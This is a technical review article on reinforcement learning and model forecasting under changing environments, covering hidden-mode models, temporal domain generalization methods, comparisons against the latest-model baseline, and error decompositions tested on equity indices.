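A system that controls something has to act while it is still unsure of the environment. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, usually treats the task as a Markov decision process. The process has states, such as a robot's position, and actions, such as braking. The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and action, and these probabilities stay fixed. The system receives a reward after each step.

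In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang let those probabilities and rewards depend on a hidden environment, which they call a mode. In their example of a lift in an office building, the system can observe where the lift is and which buttons have been pressed, but has to infer whether it is the morning rush, the evening rush or a quiet period. The modes follow a Markov chain that is unaffected by what the lift does. They concede that in some applications the system's actions do affect the mode.

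Merging mode and state into a single hidden state allows the use of general methods for partially observed processes, but it discards structure that keeps the number of parameters down. For M modes, N states and K actions, the hidden-mode model has N²MK + M² parameters and the general one has M²N²K. Choi and colleagues tested both on a traffic problem in which two lights let cars from either side through a single lane. The problem has 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, so the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the general one has 1,152. A version of Baum–Welch for the hidden-mode model learned faster and became accurate with less data. It could also handle several hundred states with a few modes, while the general version did not finish in a reasonable time.

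They assumed that the number of modes was known, and did not address how a system should explore while it is still learning the model. In *Regime Switching Bandits*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues address exploration in a simpler setting, where a system repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs depend on a hidden regime. Their algorithm learns the transition matrix as it chooses. They prove that its total shortfall against a benchmark grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows.

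### An unknown number of environments

The method in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (Ren, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) needs only an upper bound on the number of environments, or contexts. It uses a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process as a prior distribution over transition matrices. This process first draws an overall weight for each context. The weights tend to shrink along the list, so a few contexts receive most of the total. It then draws every row of the matrix around those weights, so the same few contexts are likely to come next whatever the present context is. The process is "sticky" because it adds weight to staying in the present context.

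Unneeded contexts still receive some probability. After fitting the model, Ren and colleagues calculate each context's long-run share and delete those below a threshold. If a deleted context lay between two others, the transitions that passed through it now run directly from one to the other.

Their main test is a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it in two contexts, one of which reverses the force of every push. When they allowed between 4 and 10 contexts, the third most common had a long-run share below 1%, even when they deleted none during training. When they allowed 100, its share was 13.7%, and deleting contexts during training with a threshold of 1% reduced it to 0.9%. They conclude that overestimating the number of contexts is safe. That seems right for moderate overestimates, but with a limit of 100 the result depends on the deletion threshold, since a threshold of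 10% left the third context with a 5% share.

The filter works as it did for the icy pavement, except that the evidence is now the system's own movement. If the cart goes left after a push to the right, the reversed context is the better explanation. Ren and colleagues prove that the best action depends only on the observed state and the filter's belief about the context. On the task with reversed force, their learned policy scored 85.4, about the same as a policy that was told the true context (84.5). A method that assumes the context stays the same throughout an episode scored 3.5. A recurrent neural network, which could in principle have learned to track the context, scored −0.2. In a drone simulation with weakened motors, their policy scored 28.4, a policy that was told the true context scored 36.1, and a policy that ignored the context scored −0.8.

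The method also merges contexts that call for the same behaviour. When the second context halved the force instead of reversing it, the model kept only one context if the deletion threshold was high, and still solved the cart task. A push in the same direction works in both contexts, so distinguishing them would have helped little.

### One forecast for a whole episode

Some environments vary in ways that can't be reduced to a short list, because quantities such as wind strength or the weight of a load can take any value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) describes the environment with continuous hidden parameters that stay fixed during an episode and change before the next one. Its system, LILAC, uses one neural network to infer the parameters from a finished episode and another to predict the next parameters from the sequence so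 far. The policy takes the predicted values as an input, so it can act on them from the first step of the next episode.

In one simulated task, a robot arm has to reach an unseen target that moves 0.5 radians around a circle after each episode. LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than three standard methods on this task and in three other simulations. Its performance on the arm task hardly changed when Xie and colleagues varied the movement between 0.2 and 0.8 radians. But regular movement around a circle is about as predictable as an environment can be, and none of the three methods was a persistence forecast, which would reuse the parameters from the last episode. At 0.5 radians, that forecast would miss the target by about half the circle's radius. LILAC should beat it easily, but the margin would show how much the prediction adds.

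LILAC keeps its prediction for the entire episode, even if the first few steps show that it was wrong. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between moving and fixed targets to imprecise predictions, and suggest updating them during the episode.

A later system does this for a different kind of shift. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that learn from a fixed dataset and then run with faulty sensors. In each episode, the sensors add an unknown constant to the observed position. The constants follow real time series, and the system learns their past values only after a delay. A pretrained forecasting model, Lag-Llama, predicts a range of values for the constant in each coming episode.

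The system, FORL, then compares this range with the agent's movements. Subtracting one position from the next cancels out a constant error, so the changes in position are reliable even though the positions are not. An agent in a maze that moves north three steps and hits a wall must have started three steps south of some wall. A second model generates all the places consistent with the recent movements. For each coordinate separately, FORL then chooses the forecast value that best matches one of these places.

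| Task | No correction | Forecast only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, average of five series | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Large maze, average of five series | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Large maze, first series only | 16.2 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Kitchen tasks, average of five series | 13.8 | 18.1 | 21.3 |

The scores are normalised, and higher is better. On the first series in the large maze, acting on the forecast alone was worse than ignoring the error, but the forecast was still useful in combination with the movements. Ada and colleagues also tried the second model without any forecast, and it did about as well as the methods that relied on forecasts. FORL handles only errors that add a constant to the observations, so it would not cover a sensor that exaggerated every distance by a tenth.

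### Correcting a wrong transition matrix

In all these systems, observations can make up for a poor forecast to some extent. Ren and colleagues tested whether observations can also make up for assuming the wrong kind of transition rule. In one experiment, the next context depended on the previous context instead of the current one, which violates the Markov property. In another, the cart's position determined the context, which alternated between narrow bands along the track. They report that the model identified the contexts correctly in both, although the transitions it had learned were almost certainly wrong. They attribute this to the model's heavy reliance on the observed history of states.

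The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a set of plotted examples from two simple experiments, without error rates. The history is also unusually informative if the contexts differ as much as a normal push and a reversed one, because a single movement is nearly enough to tell them apart. A wrong matrix does more damage when the evidence is weaker. Suppose colder weather raises the chance that normal pavement freezes in any given minute from 5% to 20%, but the robot's filter still uses the old matrix. The filter starts out certain that the pavement is normal, and then the wheels slip every minute.

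| Slips so far | Belief in ice, old matrix | Belief in ice, correct matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None (forecast for the first minute) | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 81% | 95% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% |

The two beliefs take about four minutes to agree. If the sensor were right 99% of the time in both environments, the belief after the first slip would be 84% with the old matrix and 96% with the correct one.

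The correction comes too late if the damage happens before the evidence arrives. A robot that goes downhill at normal speed may fall in the first icy minute, when the belief is still 5%. Ren and colleagues show that even a perfect model has this problem, because it can recognise a switch only from the state that follows. The first action in a new context is therefore usually based on the old one, and every missed switch loses the difference in value between that action and the right one. FORL likewise relies on its forecast alone during the first steps of an episode. If environments are short, those steps can make up most of the time spent in them.

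Evidence about the present also does little to improve forecasts further ahead. If the robot is on normal pavement now, the old matrix gives a 33% chance of ice in ten minutes, and the correct matrix gives 75%. Knowing that there is no ice yet doesn't reduce that gap, and an operator has to decide whether to send the robot on a ten-minute trip before any wheel slip could reveal ice.

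## Can a model be prepared for an environment it has never met?

Storing a model for each environment helps only if environments come back, and often they don't. Suppose the delivery robot judges each stretch of pavement by its measured brightness and roughness. On a plot of the two, a straight line through a fixed point separates safe stretches from unsafe ones. As the town replaces its paving and the camera ages, the best line tilts from 10 degrees in the first year to 20 in the second and 30 in the third. The robot has no stored model for the fourth year and no column for it in its transition matrix. The operator can still try to prepare a model by assuming that the line will keep tilting as it has so far.

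Researchers call this task temporal domain generalization. They divide the past into periods, or domains, numbered 1 to T, each with its own distribution Pₜ(x, y), and try to build a model for a later period without data from it. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a discrete version, where the periods are equally spaced and the target is period T + 1, from a continuous one, where the periods are irregularly spaced and the target can be any future time.

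The simplest solution is the latest-model baseline, which uses the most recently trained model unchanged. For drifting environments, it is the equivalent of a persistence forecast, which predicts that current conditions will continue. Any more elaborate method has to beat this baseline.

### What extrapolation risks

Adding the last change to the latest angle gives 30 + (30 − 20) = 40 degrees, while the latest model stays at 30.

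| Best line in the fourth year | Error of the extrapolation | Error of the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 40° (the trend continues) | 0° | 10° |
| 30° (the line stays put) | 10° | 0° |
| 20° (the line turns back) | 20° | 10° |

If the line stays at 30 degrees or turns back to 20, the latest model is 10 degrees closer than the extrapolation. If the only other possible outcome is that the trend continues, extrapolation has the smaller average error only when that outcome is more likely than not.

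Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the estimates it starts from. The operator has to estimate each angle from a limited number of examples. Suppose these estimates have independent errors with standard deviation s. The extrapolation is twice the third estimate minus the second, so its error has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) s, or 2.24s. If s is 5 degrees, extrapolating has no advantage even when the true line moves to exactly 40 degrees, because both forecasts have a root-mean-square error of 11.2 degrees.

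### Extrapolating the data

One approach is to forecast the distribution of the data and then train a model on the forecast. Lampert (2014), in *Predicting the Future Behavior of a Time-Varying Probability Distribution*, does this in four steps:

1. Summarise the examples from each period as a vector μₜ, the average of a long (possibly infinite) list of their features. With a suitable list, this average determines the distribution completely.
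2. Use regression to find a linear rule A that turns each period's vector into the next one, μₜ₊₁ = Aμₜ + εₜ, where εₜ is a random error that averages zero.
3. Apply the rule once more, to the latest vector, to get a forecast for period T + 1.
4. If necessary, generate a set of new examples that matches the forecast.

The fourth step is often unnecessary, because the forecast is a weighted combination of the old examples and a classifier can learn from those directly. Suppose wet pavement makes up 10%, 20% and 30% of the robot's images in three successive years, and neither wet nor dry pavement changes in appearance. The fitted rule then gives the third year's images a weight of 2 and the second year's a weight of −1, so the forecast share of wet pavement is 2 × 30% − 20% = 40%. The negative weight allows the forecast to fall outside the range of past values.

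The method again assumes a constant transition rule, here a linear one that carries each period's whole distribution to the next. Lampert proves that the forecast's error is at most the sum of three terms, which come from errors in estimating the present distribution, errors in estimating the rule, and random error in the next step. More data reduces the first two but not the third. His synthetic tests use distributions whose proportions, position or spread change smoothly, which is the case the method is designed for.

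Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DDG-DA*, also reweight past data, but their system learns from earlier periods how to choose the weights. In their stock-market example, the model for each month may use data from the preceding two years. For each month from 2011 to 2015, a predictor receives a summary of those two years and gives every example in them a probability of being sampled. Training adjusts the predictor so that the relation between inputs and outputs in the sampled data comes close to the relation in the month that followed. The trained predictor then chooses the samples for 2016 to 2020.

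Sampling probabilities can't be negative, which limits what this method can prepare a model for. It could raise the share of wet pavement to 40% by drawing more wet images. But it couldn't prepare the robot for a line at 40 degrees, because every past example between the 30-degree and 40-degree lines has the label that the new line would reverse. The method therefore works only if the next period resembles some mixture of past examples and the clues to the right mixture stay the same. Seasonal drift fits these conditions well, and Li and colleagues have seasonal and recurring patterns in mind.

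They report significant improvements in forecasting stock prices, electricity load and solar irradiance. They argue that drift in these series is mostly predictable because, when they plot each period's distribution as a point, consecutive points usually lie close together. However, consecutive points would also lie close together if each step were small and in a random direction. Gradual change is a reason to trust the latest model, but extrapolation also requires the direction of the next step to be predictable.

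### Extrapolating the model

The other main approach is to train a model on each past period and forecast the parameters of the model for the next period. The robot's model has only one parameter, the angle of the line, but a neural network has thousands or millions.

*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022) introduced DRAIN, which uses a recurrent network to generate the next set of model parameters from the sequence of past ones. It assumes that the pattern linking each model to the next will continue, and that the record is long enough to learn it. DRAIN works in equal time steps, while Koodos, from *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (2024), treats the parameters as changing continuously, so it can handle irregular intervals. Koodos uses a Koopman operator, which describes complicated motion by a linear rule in a different set of coordinates,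 and it assumes that this rule stays constant.

FreKoo++ is a more recent system of the same kind. It forecasts a model as follows:

1. It trains a model on each past period and compresses the parameters into a vector z of 32 numbers.
2. It fits the path of z over time with a sum of modes, each of which can oscillate, grow or decay: z(t) = Σₖ e^(σₖt) [bₖ cos(ωₖt) − cₖ sin(ωₖt)].
3. It separates slow, persistent modes from those that oscillate quickly or soon die out.
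4. It extends the persistent modes to the target time, holds the others at their last value, and converts the result back into a full set of parameters.

In the formula, ωₖ is a mode's frequency and σₖ is its growth rate (negative if the mode decays). FreKoo++ assumes that these rates and frequencies stay the same after the record ends. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. If no mode grows, the part of the bound due to misestimated rates and frequencies increases in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches. If a mode grows, the bound can increase exponentially, so training penalises persistent modes with positive growth.

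A neural network's parameters may also change in ways that don't reflect changes in the environment, because very different parameters can compute the same function. For example, a network might add the outputs of two units, each of which multiplies the input by its weight and replaces negative results with zero. With weights of 1 and 3, it turns any positive input x into 4x. If retraining swaps the units, the weights become 3 and 1 and the function is unchanged. Extrapolating from (1, 3) and (3, 1) gives (5, −1), which turns x into 5x even though the environment has not changed.

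*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) demonstrated the problem on synthetic data whose true parameters followed a smooth cubic curve. A linear regression recovered the curve and extrapolated it well. A neural network trained on each step's data did about as well as the regression, but extrapolating its parameters worked much less well. Starting each period's training from the previous period's parameters helps, because successive models then stay close together.

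### Averaging models from different times

A more cautious method combines past models without going beyond them. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces one version, called TEA. TEA trains a base model on all past periods together, then fine-tunes it on one period at a time, from the newest to the oldest, with a penalty on large changes. This produces an expert for each period. TEA's final model is a weighted average of the experts' parameters. To set the weights, TEA finds the main directions in which the experts differ, forecasts the next position along each, and gives more weight to experts near the forecast.

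In the simplest version of the formula, each expert's weight is proportional to how much closer that expert is to the forecast than the farthest expert is. With lines at 10, 20 and 30 degrees and a forecast of 40, the distances are 30, 20 and 10, so the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The weighted average is a line at 26.7 degrees, which is further from the forecast than the latest model, at 30. No set of positive weights could move the average past 30. Averaging does reduce noise, however. If the estimated angles have independent errors with standard deviation s, the average's error has a standard deviation of 0.75s, compared with s for the latest model and 2.24s for the extrapolation.

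TEA assumes the distribution shifts smoothly, so experts from neighbouring periods are useful for the next one. It needs the forecast only to rank the experts. Across seven image and text benchmarks, ordinary training on all past data averaged 72.7% accuracy on future periods. The expert for the latest period reached 74.1%, an equal-weight average of the experts 74.6%, and TEA 75.8%.

TEA beat a form of the latest-model baseline by 1.7 points, and it was ahead on all seven benchmarks. It is less clear how much the forecast contributed. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the past periods of a collection of school yearbook photographs, which removes any trend, accuracy fell only from 95.95% to 95.47%. Ordinary training reached 88.46%, so the shuffled version kept nearly all of the improvement. On satellite images, shuffling lowered accuracy from 62.45% to 60.85%, erasing more than half of the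 improvement over ordinary training. They also reversed the weights, which lowered average accuracy over all seven benchmarks to 70.05%, below ordinary training. This shows that favouring old experts is harmful, but weights that simply favoured recent experts, with no forecast, might do as well as TEA's.

### When the correct answers arrive late

Sometimes inputs from the new environment are available before the correct answers are. A forecast of electricity demand for the next 24 hours can't be fully checked until those hours have passed. The newest complete training example is therefore a day old, and a model that keeps learning from such examples adapts to conditions that may have passed.

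*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes Proceed, a system that estimates how the current input differs from recent training examples and adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. It learns how to make these adjustments from a variety of synthetic drifts. On five real datasets, it improved forecasts more than existing methods that update the model as answers arrive.

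Proceed has an easier task than the methods above because it already has some inputs from the new environment. It assumes that the drift is visible in the inputs and that a given visible change calls for the same adjustment as it did in training. If the same input starts to need a different answer, as when the dark sheen on the pavement is ice instead of water, Proceed has no information about the change until the correct answers arrive.

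### Testing against the latest model

Madaan, Chopra and Cho asked whether any method that uses only past data reliably beats the latest model. They trained a model on each period in turn, starting from the previous period's parameters, and compared ways of producing a model for later periods:

- the latest model, unchanged
- an average of past models
- the latest model with all its parameters multiplied by the same number slightly below 1, which they call downscaling
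- an extrapolation that adds a multiple α of the last change in parameters

They ran experiments on six tasks. Two used monthly news articles from 2012 to 2016, with forecasts 12 months ahead. One of these was to predict text and the other was to write summaries. The other four tasks were to predict gender from yearbook photographs, the topic of a news item from its headline, the subject of a research paper from its title, and land use from satellite images. They made forecasts from many starting points in each record and chose settings such as α by simulating an earlier forecast, so that no future data could influence the choice. The table shows average accuracy on the four classification tasks and includes a model trained on all past data together.

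| Method | Yearbook photographs, 10 years ahead | Headlines, 3 years | Paper titles, 6 years | Satellite images, 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Downscaling | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | – |
| All past data together | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |

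One cell is empty because the result reported for it seems to contain a misprint, with a worst-case accuracy higher than the average. Extrapolation came last on the other three tasks. On satellite images, training on all past data beat the latest model by half a point. A method that penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data beat the latest model by 0.2 points on the yearbook photographs, but was 14 points worse on satellite images. Both gains are about the size of the variation between runs, or smaller.

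On the news tasks, Madaan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the text that appears. For summaries over the next two years, extrapolation had a perplexity of 9.27, the latest model 7.58 and downscaling 7.56. Downscaling was the only method that never made the news models noticeably worse, but it doesn't forecast anything. Madaan and colleagues suggest it helps by making the model less confident in patterns specific to the latest data.

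They also used data from the future to choose α for the summaries, to give extrapolation its best chance. The best value changed from month to month. It was often below 1, meaning a smaller step than the last one, and sometimes negative. In the negative months, the best model was back in the direction of the previous one, as if the robot's line had turned from 30 degrees towards 20.

These results are strong evidence against extrapolating the parameters of a large network in a straight line. They are weaker evidence against DRAIN and Koodos, which Madaan and colleagues did not test because predicting every parameter takes too much computation for large models and most datasets have too few periods. Their averaging was also simpler than TEA's. They trained each model on one period's data alone, starting from the previous period's model. This keeps neighbouring models close, but models many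 periods apart can still differ a lot. TEA starts with a model trained on all the past data and penalises large changes during fine-tuning. These differences may explain why averaging did worse than the latest model in one study and better in the other, although both used the yearbook, headline, paper-title and satellite data.

### Why the methods' own tests look better

The papers that introduce these methods report much larger gains. The table below gives the errors that Yu and colleagues reported. Sequential fine-tuning is their closest comparison to the latest-model baseline, because it also trains on each period in turn and uses the final model.

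| Benchmark | Source of the drift | Sequential fine-tuning | DRAIN | Koodos | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moon-shaped classes | Rotation by 18° per period | 16.7% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation by 15° per period | 10.1% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Electricity demand | Seasons and gradual change | 27.3% | 12.7% | – | 10.1% |
| Popularity of online news | Slight real drift | 34.0% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 31.1% |
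| Yearbook photographs | Fashion and photographic style | 11.0% | 10.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| House prices, by year (mean absolute error) | The property market | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.3 |

The proportional gains are by far the largest on the moons, where the drift is perfectly regular by design. The coefficients of a straight line turning at a constant speed follow a cosine and a sine, which a single FreKoo++ mode with no growth describes exactly. Gains on real data are more uneven. DRAIN did worse than sequential fine-tuning on online news, and every method's improvement on house prices is small. But the gains on electricity demand and yearbook photographs are substantial, so regular drift also occurs in real data.

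The continuous versions of the rotation benchmarks don't require a model for a new environment, because nearly every angle in the test periods has already occurred in training. The data turn by 18 degrees per unit of time, completing a circle every 20 units, and the training periods cover roughly the first 35 of 50 units, or about one and three-quarter turns. The task is therefore to recognise a cycle. On the rotating digits, sequential fine-tuning had an error of 57.1%, while a single model trained on all past periods together had an error of 6.6%, close to the 3.8% of FreKoo++.

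The choice of baseline matters on real data too. On the yearbook photographs, FreKoo++ halves the error of sequential fine-tuning, but training on all the past photographs together gave an error of 8.6%, which FreKoo++ lowers by only about a third. Liu and colleagues report that TEA outperforms earlier methods by up to 69%. That figure comes from an image benchmark where TEA reached 67.0% accuracy and the earlier method 39.4%, but ordinary training on all past data reached 63.2%.

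DRAIN looks weaker in tests by other researchers. When Liu and colleagues compared methods that receive data one period at a time, DRAIN beat ordinary sequential training on only two of seven benchmarks. On the five largest, DRAIN predicted only the network's final layer because predicting more was impractical. TEA beat sequential training on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but it also used a stored tenth of the past data, which sequential training did not have.

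The tests also differ in how many futures they cover. In their discrete benchmarks, Yu and colleagues test every method on a single final period. They repeat the training five times with different random seeds, so the margins of error reflect only variation in training. If the robot's line happens to reach 40 degrees in the fourth year, a test on that year alone will always favour extrapolation. Madaan and colleagues average over many starting points, including those from which the trend did not continue.

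An operator can do the same with their own records before relying on an extrapolation. For each past period, they forecast the next one using only the data available at the time, then compare the result with the latest-model baseline. Lines at 10, 20 and 30 degrees allow only one such test. Extrapolating from the first two correctly gives 30 degrees, but one success is weak evidence that the trend is more likely than not to continue, which extrapolation requires.

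## What does a wrong forecast of the environment cost?

How much evidence an operator needs before relying on a forecast depends on how much harm a wrong forecast would do. A bad weather forecast does no harm if the delivery robot does equally well in clear weather and in snow, but the number of snowy days matters a great deal if the robot makes four times as many errors in snow.

### The mix error and the risk difference

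Poudel puts this into a formula for two environments, calm and crisis. A model's risk is its average loss. Poudel counts a wrong prediction as 1 and a right one as 0, so here the risk is simply the error rate. Let R₀ be the risk in calm periods and R₁ the risk in a crisis. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share q of the future, then

R_train = (1 − π)R₀ + πR₁

R_future = (1 − q)R₀ + qR₁

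and subtracting one from the other gives

R_future − R_train = (q − π)(R₁ − R₀)

The gap is the error in the environment mix times the difference in risk between the environments. If either is zero, there is no gap. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of calculation in 1955 to separate differences in the make-up of two populations from differences in the rates within each group.

Suppose a calm day is followed by a crisis day with probability 0.02, a crisis day is followed by a calm day with probability 0.10, and the error rate is 0.10 on calm days and 0.40 on crisis days. In the long run, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6 of days are crisis days, so the average error rate is 5/6 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.40 = 0.15.

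Tomorrow's expected error rate depends on whether today is calm or a crisis day. If today is calm, the rate is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.106, which is 0.044 below the long-run average of 0.15. If today is a crisis day, it is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.37, which is 0.22 above the average. Using the long-run mix of days to forecast a single day produces these gaps, even though the transition rule is constant and the operator knows it exactly. The gaps cancel out over many days because there are five calm days for every crisis day.

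The gaps also shrink as the forecast covers a longer period. *The Derivation of Markov Chain Properties using Generalized Matrix Inverses* (2011) gives the general result that the expected number of visits to a state over n steps is n times its long-run share, plus a constant that depends on the starting state and a remainder that vanishes as n grows. So the constant matters less as n increases.

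| Period forecast | Expected crisis share, starting from calm | Error rate | Expected crisis share, starting from a crisis | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | 2% | 0.106 | 90% | 0.370 |
| Next 5 days | 5% | 0.115 | 74% | 0.323 |
| Next 20 days | 11% | 0.133 | 45% | 0.235 |
| Next 500 days | 16.4% | 0.149 | 17.9% | 0.154 |

Poudel uses the identity to derive an upper limit on future risk, assuming today is calm. The limit adds the absolute value of the mix error, |p₀₁ − π|, times a measure of how much the environments differ. Here p₀₁ is the chance that a crisis follows a calm day. In the example, the absolute value turns a reduction of 0.044 into an increase of at least 0.044, so the limit is at least 0.194 when the true risk is 0.106. The absolute value has the same effect whenever environments tend to last and crises are harder for the model, because p₀₁ is then always smaller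 than π. The limit is valid, but it is too cautious on calm days and does not cover crisis days, when the risk is far above average.

A better forecast lowers the expected error rate only if it changes the operator's choice of model, so the reduction can differ from the gap. Suppose the operator could switch to a second model, with error rates of 0.12 in calm periods and 0.25 in a crisis. At the long-run mix, its error rate is slightly lower than the first model's, 0.142 against 0.15. If the operator chooses it for that reason on the day after a calm day, the expected error rate will be 0.123 instead of 0.106. The wrong forecast adds 0.017 to the expected error rate, less than half of the 0.044 gap. It would have added nothing if the same model had the lower error rate at both mixes.

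### When the risks change too

The identity assumes that R₀ and R₁ stay the same and only the mix changes. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a more general formula that drops this assumption. Let Z₀(x) be the average loss on cases with features x in the old data, and Z₁(x) the average loss on such cases in the new data. The change in average loss is then

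(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new cases. The part in brackets comes from a change in which cases occur, and the rest from a change in the loss on a given kind of case. If x records only the environment, the part in brackets is Poudel's identity.

Suppose crises make up 30% of a later period, and the error rate in a crisis has risen from 0.40 to 0.50. The overall error rate rises from 0.15 to 0.22. The changed mix accounts for 0.04 of the increase, and the higher error rate in crises accounts for the other 0.03, which even a perfect forecast of the mix would have missed.

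Averages can also hide a large loss in a small group of cases. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. That drop may not matter clinically, but it could be much larger for one group of patients. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether any sufficiently large group has had an unacceptable decline, then look for the variables that explain it.

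### What a long record is worth

An operator has to estimate the risks and the mix from data, and 2,000 consecutive days contain less information than 2,000 independent ones. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains that an observation adds less information when earlier observations partly predict it. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the actual data.

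Poudel divides the record into blocks long enough for their starting points to be almost independent, and gets a lower bound on the effective sample size:

n_eff ≥ ng / (ln(nC) + 2)

Here n is the number of days, g is one minus the absolute value of the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, and C is a constant in the bound on how fast dependence fades. In the example, the eigenvalue is 0.98 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.88, so g is 0.12. C is 6, the reciprocal of the long-run crisis share, so the lower bound for 2,000 days is 240 / 11.4, or about 21 blocks.

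Poudel's guarantee includes a margin for sampling error of 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2n_eff)), where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails and n_eff is the effective number of independent days. At δ = 0.05, the margin would be 0.09 for 2,000 independent days, but it is 0.89 for 21. Adding a training error of 0.15 already brings the total above 1, the highest possible error rate, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any error rate.

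The figure of 21 is pessimistic. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that dividing the sample size by the block length treats the data as if each block were one observation repeated. They prove that for squared error and a wide range of model classes, slow-fading dependence affects only a term that becomes negligible with enough data. Poudel's loss is not squared error, so the theorem does not apply directly, but a simpler calculation for estimating the crisis share alone also gives a higher figure. Persistence multiplies the variance of that estimate by (1 + 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 16, so 2,000 days give the same precision as roughly 128 independent ones.

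### A crisis missing from the training data

No record, however long, helps with an environment it doesn't contain. Poudel proves a lower bound for this case (π = 0) by comparing two possible worlds that look the same in training.

Suppose the robot has trained only in mild weather. In freezing weather, 40% of its images show a dark sheen that never appears in mild weather. The sheen either always means dangerous ice or is always harmless, and the robot can't tell which from its training data. Whatever rule it learns for the sheen will be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases. In that case, its error rate in freezing weather is at least 0.20 above the best possible. If the chance of freezing weather tomorrow is 0.02, the expected excess error is at least 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. Over a long period in which a sixth of the days were freezing, it would average at least 0.033.

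To reduce this loss, the robot needs to know what the sheen means. It can't learn that from more mild days, and even a perfect forecast of frost predicts only how often the sheen will appear. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) draws this distinction when it splits a rise in loss into three parts, which come from hard cases that were already common in training, changes in the relation between features and outcomes, and poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training.

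If the training data include some freezing days, Poudel's worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_eff, which can still be slow. If the robot has 21 effective observations, a sixth of them are from freezing weather, and 40% of those show the sheen, it has only 1.4 informative examples. In a milder case, where frost only makes familiar kinds of difficult pavement more common, a model trained without frost could still do well.

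### Ten equity indices

Poudel tested the theory on daily closing prices from 2000 to 2025 for ten share indices, four American, four European and two Asian. Five types of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, predicted whether an index would rise or fall the next day. Each model trained on eight years of data and ran on the next two, then both periods moved forward two years. This gave 84 windows over the ten indices.

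For each window, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the mix error by an estimate of how easily a classifier can tell calm days from crisis days. Spearman's rank correlation measures how consistently windows with larger penalties also had larger gaps. It is 1 if ranking the windows by penalty and by gap gives the same order, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Forecast of the crisis share | Correlation with the size of the gap | 95% interval |
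|---|---|---|
| The share that actually occurred in the test period | 0.729 | 0.635 to 0.801 |
| The chance of going from calm to crisis, estimated from the training period | 0.084 | −0.097 to 0.272 |

With the realised mix, the correlation was positive for all ten indices. It ranged from 0.372 for the Dow Jones to 0.949 for the Euro Stoxx 50, which had only five windows. Poudel concludes that regimes are "obvious in hindsight, invisible in foresight", and offers the method as a way to diagnose failures afterwards but does not claim that it can forecast them.

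The study is a single-author preprint, and at least one of its results needs correcting. In a simulation, the penalty correlates with the gap at 0.716. According to the main text, this penalty uses the realised future mix, but an appendix lists the same 0.716 as a result from training data only and gives it the interval that belongs to the real-data figure of 0.729.

### Why 0.729 is partly mechanical

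The penalty is the mix error, |q − π|, times the classifier's estimate, and the size of the gap is the mix error times |R₁ − R₀|. The classifier's estimate is nearly the same in every window, at 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it hardly affects how the penalty ranks the windows. The correlation between the penalty and the size of the gap is therefore close to the correlation between the mix error and the mix error times |R₁ − R₀|.

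In 1897, Karl Pearson found that dividing two random quantities by the same third one produces a correlation of around 0.5 when all three vary by the same proportion, as *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* describes. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) discuss a version of this problem from stroke research in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. The change in a patient's score is calculated from the first score, so the two are correlated even if scores before and after recovery are unrelated. If those scores are also equally variable, the correlation is −0.71, and zero is the wrong standard of comparison.

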